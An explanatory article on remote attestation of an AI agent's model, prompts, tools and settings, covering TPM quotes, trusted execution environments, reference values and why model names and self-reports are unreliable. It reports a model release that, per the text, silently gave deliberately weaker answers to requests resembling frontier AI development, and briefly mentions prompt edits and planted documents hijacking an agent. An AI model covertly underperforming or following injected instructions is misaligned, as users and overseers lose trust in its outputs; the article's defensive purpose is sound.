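# Attestation of AI system composition: measuring the model, prompts, tools and configuration instead of trusting self-declaration

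## What is an AI system made of, and how can one computer measure another?

In remote attestation, one computer gives another signed evidence of what it is running. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, designed a version for ordinary PCs in response to the malware of the late 1990s, and a company can use it to keep altered laptops off its network. Attestation of an AI system's composition applies the same procedure to the parts that determine how the system acts, which are its model, prompts, tools and settings. The usual alternative is self-declaration, in which the system or its operator makes a statement about those parts that nobody independently checks. Attestation replaces this statement with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of each part, computed by something other than the part itself.

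Suppose a university registrar's office uses an agent, an AI system that acts through other software instead of only answering questions. The office approved it in September with one model, one system prompt and two tools, one for reading student records and one for writing to them. Every request the agent makes must pass through a gateway, software that allows or blocks access to the records database. In November, a request to change a grade arrives in the agent's name with the right credentials. Nothing in the request shows whether the program that sent it still has the model, prompt and tools that the office approved.

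### The parts of the agent

In September the office approved a composition, meaning a particular set of parts in a particular arrangement. Suppose the university runs an openly published model on its own server, which is the easiest case to measure. The intervals in the last column are rough and differ a lot between organisations.

| Component | In the registrar's agent | Who can change it | How often it tends to change |
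|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The billions of numbers that training produced | The developer that publishes them; the server team that installs them | Every few months |
| Adapters | A small set of extra weights that tunes the model to university paperwork | The contractor who trains them | After each retraining |
| Serving software | The program that loads the weights and generates text, with its operating system and drivers | The server team | Weekly or monthly, with security patches |
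| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation | Anyone with write access to one text file | Any day |
| Tools | The code that reads and writes records, and the descriptions that explain to the model how to call it | The database team or an outside supplier | With each release |
| Permissions | The list of records and operations open to the agent | The gateway's administrators | When duties change |
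| Settings | Randomness of the output, length limits, which model file a name points to | Whoever can edit the configuration | Any time, even per request |

Several groups can change this agent without consulting one another. Most of their changes are harmless, and some, such as patching the serving software, are good practice. A check that flags every change will therefore raise alerts often, usually for harmless changes.

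Easy edits can also matter more than difficult ones. Replacing the weights means moving many gigabytes. Adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to grant any request from a certain email address takes a few seconds and leaves the weights unchanged.

The table omits the runtime context, which consists of the conversation, retrieved documents, tool results and memory. This context changes with each interaction. It can influence the agent's behaviour as strongly as the system prompt does, and nobody approving the agent in September could have listed it in advance.

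### What a key proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest. Changing one comma in the system prompt produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. So 32 bytes can identify a file of a hundred gigabytes. The fingerprint of a composition is the digest, or set of digests, that represents all its parts together. Getting from a model, a prompt and some tools to one fingerprint takes more decisions than one might expect.

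A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name.

The registrar's agent also has a private key, stored in a file on the server. The agent's program reads the key at startup and signs each request with it. If someone edits the system prompt, the key doesn't change, so the signatures still verify. They also verify if someone replaces the model, or copies the key to another machine and runs an entirely different program there. A valid signature shows that the caller holds the key, which the gateway uses to identify the caller, but it doesn't show which program, model or prompt is running.

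Attestation, like authentication, relies on keys, but different people set them up. According to *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, internet standard RFC 9711 (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), a user or service operator sets up an authentication key, while a device manufacturer configures an attestation key and ties it to one specific device. This separation is useful to the registrar because the person who edits the prompt may well be able to read the agent's own key file, but should have no way to access a key inside a chip.

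### Remote attestation, step by step

An agent can't be trusted to hash its own files and send the digests with each request, because a tampered agent can send the September digests, which are only short constants. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes the same weakness in antivirus programs, which malware can switch off if it runs with the same privileges. The paper concludes that a computer needs a place outside its ordinary memory to record and verify the state of its software.

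On most business PCs that place is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small cryptographic chip on the motherboard. The chip is passive, partly because its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. It answers commands but never reads the computer's memory, so another component has to do the hashing and send it the result. For this reason, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) count the TPM and whatever supplies its hashes as one measuring unit in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which gives the field its common vocabulary.

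The component that starts the hashing, called the root of trust, has nothing beneath it to measure it. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. On a PC, the root of trust consists of the TPM and the first firmware that runs after power-on. Osborn and Challener want that firmware completely write-protected. An attacker who could rewrite it could send the TPM the digests of the proper software while starting something else, and every later check would pass.

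A measured boot works upwards from the root, with each layer measuring the next before starting it, so the next layer has no chance to interfere. The firmware hashes the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), sends the digest to the TPM, and only then runs the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can then measure applications, including an AI agent, in the same way, but an ordinary boot measurement ends well before it reaches a system prompt.

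The TPM stores the results in special registers, and the way it stores them is the clever part. Software cannot write a value into such a register. It can only extend it: the TPM takes the old contents, joins the new digest to the end, hashes the whole and keeps the result. Call the register R, the digest of the bootloader d₁ and that of the kernel d₂, and write ∥ for joining two strings:

```
R₀ = 32 bytes of zeros           (after power-on)
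R₁ = SHA-256(R₀ ∥ d₁)            (bootloader measured)
R₂ = SHA-256(R₁ ∥ d₂)            (kernel measured)
   = SHA-256(SHA-256(R₀ ∥ d₁) ∥ d₂)
```

Each step turns 64 bytes into 32, so one register can record any number of components without growing. The result depends on the order, so measuring the kernel first would give a different R₂.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader. The write-protected firmware measures the replacement, whose digest is d₁′, and the register becomes R₁′ = SHA-256(R₀ ∥ d₁′). The attacker's code then runs and can send the TPM any extend command. To hide the change, the attacker needs a value x such that SHA-256(R₁′ ∥ x) equals the authorised R₂. Such an x may not exist, and if it does, no known method of finding it beats trying on the order of 2²⁵⁶ candidates. The TPM also has no command to undo an extend. Restarting the machine clears the register, but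 the write-protected firmware then runs first and measures the bad bootloader again.

Osborn and Challener explain this by treating the hash function as one-to-one, which is imprecise. The function takes in 64 bytes and puts out 32, so different inputs must sometimes share an output, and security depends on nobody being able to find such a pair. This was less secure than it should have been under TPM 1.2, the version then in use, which had 20-byte registers and supported only the older function SHA-1. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 digest should take about 2⁸⁰ evaluations, but Osborn and Challener report that by 2013 published attacks had cut the estimate to about 2⁶¹·⁵, some 370,000 times less work. TPM 2.0 leaves the choice of algorithm open, and PCs with it support SHA-256.

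Measured boot doesn't block anything, so an altered bootloader is measured and still runs. In contrast, Microsoft's Secure Boot has the firmware verify the bootloader's signature before executing it. With measured boot, a bad measurement has consequences only later, when somebody reads the register and compares it with the expected value. The exchange with the registrar's server works as follows.

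1. The server asks for access to the records database. The gateway sends back a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the TPM, names the registers that the gateway wants to see, and asks for a quote.
3. The TPM signs the register contents together with the nonce, using a key that it reserves for this purpose.
4. The server returns the quote, along with a log that lists the individual digests in the order in which they went into the registers.
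5. The gateway checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values, which are the digests on record from the approval.

Without the nonce, anyone who had recorded a good quote in September could replay it in November. Lundblade and colleagues require at least 64 bits of randomness in a nonce. An attacker who had collected signed quotes for a million guessed nonces would then have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance that a new nonce matched one of them.

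Step 4 includes the log because a wrong R₂ shows only that something differs, not what differs. With the log, the gateway can repeat the extend operations, check whether the result matches the signed value, and then examine the digests one by one. The log needs no protection of its own, since an altered log will not reproduce the signed register.

The signature also covers a few other fields. *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial on the TPM 2.0 format, lists the name of the signing key, the extra data supplied by the caller (where the nonce goes), a clock reading with counts of resets and restarts, the firmware version, the selection of registers and one digest over their contents. If the reset count rises from one quote to the next, the machine has rebooted between them. The signed structure begins with a fixed marker showing that the TPM generated it. The TPM will not use an attestation key to sign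 outside data that begins with this marker, so software on the server cannot get a forged quote signed.

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the signature it relies on, and a large enough quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in common use. The Trusted Computing Group has begun to address this in its *TPM 2.0 Library* specification. The current edition is Version 185, of March 2026, and the group's announcement, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), lists support for attestation keys that use ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. The group's president expects full migration across the industry to take some time.

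A TPM can also enforce a measurement locally, without a gateway. Osborn and Challener call this sealing. Software asks the TPM to encrypt a secret so that it can be decrypted only while certain registers hold certain values. Microsoft's BitLocker protects its disk encryption key this way, so the disk stays locked if the bootloader changes. The university could seal the agent's private key in the same way, and a copy of the sealed file would be useless on another machine. Sealing would not protect against an edited prompt unless some component had measured the prompt into one of those registers.

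The main limit of this technique is that a register records what the machine loaded, not what is in memory now. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug to alter the running system an hour after boot, no component sends an extend command, and R₂ stays at its authorised value. A quote taken the next day will carry a new nonce and a valid signature over the old measurement. The same happens without an attacker when a program rereads a changed configuration file that nobody measures again.

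### Who does what

In the exchange above, the gateway did nearly everything. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into roles, which are worth keeping separate because trust can be misplaced in each one.

The attester, which here is part of the university's server, produces evidence. It consists of a target environment, which is the software being measured, and an attesting environment, which does the measuring and signing. The two need some isolation from each other, or the target could tamper with its own report. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, which the relying party acts on. For the registrar, the relying party is the gateway, and the verifier might be a service that the university's security team runs for every department.

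These three depend on others who are absent when the request arrives. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly. A reference value provider supplies the values for comparison. For boot software this is usually also the manufacturer, but only the people who approved the registrar's agent can say which system prompt they approved. The owners of the verifier and the relying party write the policies that each applies. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify those policies, the endorsements or the reference values can break the process without touching the attester. For example, the attacker could add a digest to the list of authorised fingerprints, which is much easier than defeating SHA-256.

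The verifier's policy may require a measured value to equal a reference value, belong to a set of reference values, or fall within a range. A range works for a firmware version number but not for a hash, because similar hashes don't indicate similar software. Hashes must match exactly, so even a harmless patch requires a new entry in the list of reference values before the patched server can pass.

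Evidence can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to any gateway that asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model puts less load on the verifier, which checks the server occasionally instead of at each request, but the gateway then relies on a result that may be hours old. A single machine can also act as both verifier and relying party, as the registrar's gateway did in the five steps.

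Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about that system. Attestation supplies information about trustworthiness. In one of their examples, which is close to the registrar's problem, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic patient records to any machine not known to be in a good state, "for some value of 'good'", which somebody has to define.

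A good measurement also doesn't remove the need for identification. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a company may not want every healthy laptop of a certain make on its network, only the laptops it owns. Similarly, if a student set up a second server with the September composition in a dormitory, it would produce correct digests. The gateway needs to know who is calling and what is running, with assurance that both answers concern the same machine.

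### How recent is the evidence?

Evidence that was accurate when it was produced can become outdated. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to find out how old it is, each of which requires something different from the parties.

Timestamps are the most direct method. The attester includes the time in the signed evidence, and the verifier checks that it differs from the verifier's own clock by less than a threshold, with some allowance for clocks that disagree. Both sides need trustworthy clocks, which is an obstacle because many trusted execution environments, the isolated areas inside processors, have no clock of their own and would have to rely on one outside their protection.

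Nonces don't require a common clock, because only the party that sent the nonce keeps time. That party can be sure that the signature was made after the nonce. Using nonces adds a round trip, and the sender must keep track of each outstanding nonce.

Epoch identifiers let a verifier check that evidence is recent. A distributor periodically sends the same identifier to everybody, attesters include the latest one in their evidence, and the verifier accepts any that match its short list of recent identifiers. A verifier with thousands of attesters therefore needs to keep only a few values. But the distributor becomes a target. An attacker who can tamper with the identifiers can hold all participants in one epoch indefinitely, and one who can only delay them may get a verifier to accept old evidence as new.

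None of the three, used in the plain way, dates the measurement itself. Suppose the registrar's server booted nine days ago. The gateway sends a nonce at 10:00:00, the server signs its evidence at 10:00:01, and the verdict is ready at 10:00:02. The simple check compares the time of the verdict with the time of the nonce, gets two seconds, and passes. Yet the values in the evidence date from the boot. To catch this, Birkholz and colleagues add a second term:

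```
(time of verdict − time of nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold
```

That comes to nine days and a few seconds, so a verifier with a threshold of an hour or a day would reject the measurement. The second bracket relies on the attester to report correctly how long ago it took the measurement, so the verifier has to trust that report or do without it. A nine-day-old measurement may still be accurate, since the threshold only limits how long a change could have gone unnoticed.

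The attester's state can still change immediately after it signs, and Birkholz and colleagues accept this race as unavoidable. Freshness checks shorten the window to a length the relying party accepts, but an attacker could still act within it.

### A standard format for the evidence

RFC 9334 does not specify a format for sending evidence. The Entity Attestation Token of Lundblade and colleagues provides one, in which evidence is a signed list of claims, each with a name and a value. An entity may be a phone, a chip, an app or a process, but never a person or an organisation, so a token can describe the server that runs the registrar's agent but not the company that supplied it.

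The standard's simplest example contains five claims: a nonce, a serial number, a code for the manufacturer, a software name ("Acme IoT OS") and a version ("3.1.4"). The name and version are free text. The signature shows that the device's key signed those words, but the token contains no hash of the software. The standard also offers stricter claims, and the difference between two of them is important for AI systems. A *manifests* claim relays a description written by the software's maker, while a *measurements* claim contains what processes on the device found when they inventoried or hashed the software there. A list of the agent's files shipped by the registrar's supplier is a manifest, and it stays the same however the server changes. To get a measurement, the files must be hashed on the server.

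A third claim, *measres*, reports the result of comparing measurements with reference values. The result can be success, failure, comparison not run, or measurement absent. A policy that checks only for "failure" would let the last two through.

*Submodules* let one token contain others, for machines with several parts that measure themselves separately. An inner token does not inherit claims from the outer one. If the outer token reports that debugging is off (debugging tools can read and modify a running system), the gateway must not assume that it is also off for a component with its own inner token.

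Lundblade and colleagues define no claim for a model, a prompt or a tool, though their format allows new claims, including private ones. They also set no minimum level of security. Some implementations keep the attestation key in a hardened chip and others protect it with simple software defences, but their tokens look alike. A gateway that accepts a well-formed token therefore needs a separate endorsement to establish what kind of hardware produced it.

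### Trusted execution environments and confidential GPUs

A TPM leaves a machine's administrator with a great deal of power. An administrator of the registrar's server can read the agent's memory and can change it after boot without altering any register. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes much of this power. The processor isolates the TEE from the rest of the machine and typically encrypts its memory, so that even the operating system outside cannot read it. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program in this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is better suited to software as large as an AI server.

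When a TEE starts, the processor or its security firmware hashes the initial code and data as they are loaded into the protected area. It stores the result, called the launch measurement, where the code inside cannot overwrite it. When a verifier later sends a nonce, the hardware signs a report containing the nonce and the launch measurement, using a key that traces back to a certificate from the manufacturer. The verifier then compares the measurement with a reference value, as with a TPM quote.

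The difference is that the verifier does not have to trust the machine's ordinary boot firmware, host operating system or administrators. It still has to trust the processor, the processor's own firmware and the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack those remaining parts.

The launch measurement covers only what was present at launch, which for a protected virtual machine may be little more than its firmware and kernel. Model weights, prompts and tools usually load from disk afterwards, so software inside the virtual machine has to hash them and record the digests. TDX provides registers for this that use the same extend operation as a TPM's. The chain still runs from root to application, but it starts from a different and smaller root.

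Large models also need accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A TEE that covers only the main processor is of limited use if the weights and the students' records must leave it unprotected for processing. Confidential GPUs, which Nvidia introduced with its H100, extend the protection. The GPU has its own hardware key and signs a report on its firmware and configuration. Software in the main processor's TEE checks that report, and the two sides agree on keys to encrypt everything that passes between them.

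Birkholz and colleagues would call this server a composite device. Their example is a large network router in which every slot measures itself and one main slot collects the evidence and passes it to the verifier. The processor's TEE can act as the main slot and attach the GPU's report to its own, for example as a submodule in an attestation token. Both reports have to pass, because data that a correct virtual machine sends to a GPU with altered firmware is only as safe as that firmware.

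The GPU's report does not include the model, because the weights reach the GPU as data after the firmware has started, and the GPU handles them like any other data. For the registrar's gateway to identify the running model, software inside the processor's TEE has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU.

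## Why not rely on what a system or its provider says it is?

Any self-declaration about the registrar's agent can be false, even when everybody involved is honest. This applies to the agent's own answer about which model it runs on, the supplier's published description, the server's log and the provider's name for the model. Relying on these would be far easier for the office than measuring the agent, which takes special hardware, a list of reference values and somebody to update that list after every patch.

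### The model's own answer

A language model can't inspect its own weights. When a user asks which model it is, it generates the answer like any other text, from patterns learned in training and from the prompt. The developer can train the model to give a certain name, but anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the answer more easily. If one model is replaced with another, adding one line to the prompt will usually make the new model give the old model's name.

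A system can also misidentify itself when nobody has tampered with anything. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked each of 16 models 12 indirect questions (nine for text-only models) that hid a request for the model's name, developer or country inside a story, a picture or an unrelated task. They asked each question in ten separate conversations, with up to three increasingly direct follow-ups if the model evaded it, and had another model judge the transcripts. Models explicitly claimed a wrong identity in the first person in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. The rate was much lower for newer versions, falling from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

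These rates are high partly because of how the study was designed. Krishna and Jain chose indirect questions because they expected models to answer direct ones adequately, and their default system prompt gave the model no name to repeat. They also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, so they took the advertised name as the correct answer. Still, *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer.

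Models that reason before answering seem to do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) covers four of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials but never their actual model name. An answer that is right only about the family would stay the same if someone replaced the September model with an older version.

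A wrong answer doesn't prove a swap either. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found confused identities in seven of 27 models. After comparing the models' outputs, they concluded that the confused ones were separate models, not relabeled copies, and attributed the confusion to hallucination. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's name along with its skills. Both explanations may be right for different models, and under either one, a model that hasn't been swapped can name the wrong developer. Conversely, an agent hijacked through a planted document can still name its model correctly, because the model hasn't changed.

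### The agent's published description

Agents that deal with other organisations' software often come with a public description. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents find and call one another, this description is the agent card, a file that lists details such as the agent's name, address and skills. The supplier or operator writes it. The publisher can sign the card, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the signature protects only the card's integrity, which means it shows that nobody has altered the text since the signing. If the registrar's supplier signs a card in September and an employee edits the system prompt in November, the card still passes the signature check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, does not cover identity.

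Developers publish a similar document about the model itself, called a model card, which covers its training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues classify it as a disclosure rather than a credential, because nothing in it ties the description to the weights on a particular server.

Adding a hash of the model to the description doesn't show which model is running. At least one proposed identity scheme for agents includes such a hash, with an outside issuer to vouch for it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, call this kind of hash "inert metadata". An agent with valid credentials and a good reputation could start running a different model, and nothing in the scheme would compare that model with the hash on file. In Entity Attestation Token terms, the published hash is a manifest. It is useful to the gateway only when something on the server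 hashes the weights currently there.

### The operator's log

The university's own software writes the log, and for each request it may record the time, the model and the tools that the agent called. This is useful after an incident, but the model's name generally comes from the configuration file or the provider's reply, so the entry is a copy of somebody else's declaration. The log may also not show which agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (an API is the interface through which programs call a service), and a log organised by key can't distinguish agents that share one.

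An administrator can also edit the log afterwards. Chaining the entries with hashes, as a TPM register does, would expose later edits if somebody outside the administrator's control kept the latest hash. It wouldn't expose an entry that was false when it was written. The gateway can check the boot log that accompanies a TPM quote against a signed register, but it has no comparable way to check an ordinary application log.

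Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how an accurate log can mislead. The model's safeguards passed some queries, for example on cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and users got a notice. But when a request looked like frontier AI development, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without notice. A customer's log would have recorded such a request as a normal call to Fable 5.

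Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make the safeguard visible. It had disclosed the safeguard, on page 13 of a 319-page document according to *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes it as missing from the model's documentation. Even a customer who had read page 13 couldn't have told from the log which answers were affected.

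More detailed logs help somewhat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to save the service's address, the model identifier, the response time, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the probability the model gave each token. Someone could later compare those probabilities with a known model's, which isn't possible with the model's name alone.

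### The provider's model name

So far the registrar's office has run an open model on its own server, where it can hash the model file. If it rents a hosted model instead, it has only a name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the provider decides what runs under that name.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define when such a name is good enough to carry a safety claim:

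```
r : I → S ∪ {⊥}
stable(r, i, C)  if  r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C
```

Here I is the set of identifiers and S the set of system configurations. A *resolution* r maps an identifier i, such as a model name, to a configuration, or to ⊥ if none is found. A configuration includes the weights, prompts, filters, settings, serving software and hardware. The context C covers the occasions on which people use the name, such as a period, a region or a group of customers. The name has *referential stability* in that context if it resolves to the same configuration every time.

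How stable an identifier is depends on the context. In Git, a version-control system, the hash of a saved version identifies the same content for everyone, while a branch name is designed to move to the newest version. A branch name can therefore refer to the same content for an afternoon but no longer be a useful reference to it a month later.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim *bound* if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and doesn't lead to ⊥. The second condition excludes dead names, which are also stable. An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system. If the name is unstable, the registrar's September approval is unbound, and the office can't tell whether it applies in November, even if it tested the agent well.

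Ristea and Mavroudis studied how names work in practice by examining *system_fingerprint*, a short string that OpenAI returns with each answer. OpenAI documents it as an identifier for the backend configuration and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed. The string is a label that OpenAI assigns, not a measurement. OpenAI doesn't publish its exact meaning, and outsiders can't recompute it.

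Ristea and Mavroudis kept everything on their side constant, including the account, internet address, prompt and random seed, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent requests in batches of 100 to six model names and collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 per name.

| Model name | Share of the most common string | Different strings seen |
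|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The names with dates are snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. Even for the most stable snapshot, a gateway that authorised only the most common string would have rejected 81% of requests. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no endpoint, even for a dated snapshot, resolved consistently enough to serve as a reference (an endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model).

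This evidence is convincing about the string but less so about the models. The paper defines a name as unstable if it leads to *materially* different configurations, but a customer can't tell from a new string whether the weights changed or the request merely reached a different machine. The plain name gpt-4o shared 121 strings with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. So the string may identify the snapshot together with details of the machinery. A customer can't separate the two, and OpenAI has deprecated the field that contains the string and left it out of its newer interface.

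Other evidence suggests that the output of hosted models changes while their names stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints at ten providers over more than four months, using the probabilities of single tokens. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it couldn't share details but makes changes regularly. The weights may well have stayed the same in some of these cases. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) lists many other causes, including compressed weights, new serving software, routing and different hardware. These need not affect the uptime figures that customers usually watch.

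### Honest maintenance

Most of these changes can happen without bad intent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same through both the update and the rollback, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days before the update couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

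Ristea and Mavroudis describe a similar problem with xAI's model Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and attorneys general in several US states demanded corrective action. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem, so a regulator can't easily tie its findings to either version.

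A provider can also serve different configurations to different customers at the same time, for example while testing an update in one region. A dishonest provider could tune a changed system to keep giving the old answers to questions an inspector is likely to ask. The customer sees the same name in all these cases.

Announcing a change helps, but the name still doesn't record it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled Fable 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026 to comply with an export control order. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, according to the company notice quoted in am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Programs calling the API were not switched to another model. The developer Willison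 (2026) had a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and at 6:59 pm Pacific time it started getting an error that advised using Opus 4.8.

For the registrar's gateway, an error is the better outcome, because the agent stops instead of continuing with a model that nobody approved. But many customers write fallback code that catches such an error and tries another model, so code written by the operator's own staff swaps the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider reviewing aliases, routing and fallback behaviour, partly for this reason.

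Fable 5 later returned under the same name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a newly trained safety classifier, a program that decides which requests to block and send to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was open about this, but a customer's approval that named only "Fable 5" would now have covered a different composition.

### Resellers

A model's name is even less reliable when it comes from a reseller. Official access to leading models is expensive, and unavailable in some countries, so unofficial services sell access under the official names. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. In late 2025 they tested eight models on each of three services, using a statistical test that finds the known model whose answers are most like the service's. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was a different model from the one on sale.

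The eleven cases aren't equally damning. Only four matched another developer's model. Another four matched a newer or larger model from the same family, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply, so careless routing or an error in the test seems at least as likely there as fraud. (On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged honest ones about 3% of the time.)

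Two services sold as GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they may not have been running it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition test, they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, scored 3.33% when Zhang and colleagues ran it. A second statistical test also distinguished both services from the official GPT-5, so what they served probably differed from it in some way. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not as proof of what is running or of an intent to deceive.

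Confirming the model's identity isn't enough either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three services, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues guess that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the weights matched the name, but a changed setting still gave customers a different composition. Price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy.

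### When a declaration is enough

Most commerce still relies on declarations, for good reasons. A declaration costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware. It can also cover things a hash can't reveal, such as the data a developer trained on, the intended use, or who will respond when the agent fails. The identifiers scholars use to cite papers work well enough for that purpose, even though, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, they depend on social and contractual commitments, with no technical guarantee that they will always lead to the same document.

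Declarations work best when the person relying on one can find the person who made it. Individuals who don't disclose their identity run 15 of the 17 unofficial resellers, and four of the services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. An official distributor, by contrast, is a registered company with terms of service and invoices, so a deceived customer knows whom to sue. That gives the distributor an incentive to be honest, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test official distributors and so didn't measure how much more honest they are.

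A signature strengthens that incentive because it makes a false statement hard to disown. Ramil and colleagues want every agent to carry a signed, time-limited delegation from a human owner, so that the owner can't deny responsibility for what the agent does. But Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. A supplier that lies about which model it delivered is a more ordinary case, and a contract can set the penalty in advance. The contract should also require notice of changes, because otherwise the provider could update the model without breaching it.

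For a low-stakes agent, such as one that answers questions about term dates, a signed statement from a known supplier is probably all the university needs. An agent that can change grades is a harder case because someone may alter it after the supplier signs. Penalties deter people who know that a statement is false and expect to be caught, but the supplier's September statement was true when the supplier signed it, and the employee who edits the prompt in November doesn't sign a new one. The university could demand a new statement every morning, but to sign it truthfully the supplier would first have to measure the system by hashing the files on the server.

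## How are the model, prompts, tools and settings turned into a fingerprint?

Before hashing the registrar's agent, the office has to decide which bytes represent each part and how to combine the resulting hashes. The weights fill many gigabytes, the prompt may contain blanks that a program fills in later, and a tool may run on a supplier's computer where the office can't read its code. Different choices produce different fingerprints for the same agent, so the approval record should state the choices made alongside the fingerprint.

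### Weights

SHA-256 processes a file in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this way takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The largest open models are now several hundred times bigger. The delay could be acceptable for a server that hashes its weights once at startup, but Gan and Ghodsi would prefer a check before every use, because an insider can alter a file after it has passed a check.

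Their solution uses a Merkle tree. The software cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, joins neighbouring digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one digest, the root, remains. With four blocks and a hash function H:

```
h₁ = H(b₁)    h₂ = H(b₂)    h₃ = H(b₃)    h₄ = H(b₄)
h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂)            h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄)
root = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)
```

Each block can be hashed independently, so a graphics processor can hash thousands at once. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest version ran between 11 and 269 times faster than ordinary hashing on a CPU. The 269-fold gain was for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which CPUs have built-in instructions to compute, the gain on the same graphics processor was at most 30-fold.

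The tree also makes some updates faster. Changing b₃ changes only h₃, h₃₄ and the root. A 100-gigabyte model in blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default in *Sentry*, has about 12 million blocks and 24 levels above them. If the changed block is known, computing the new root takes 25 hashes instead of about 24 million. A verifier looking for tampering has to recompute the whole tree, because any block could have changed.

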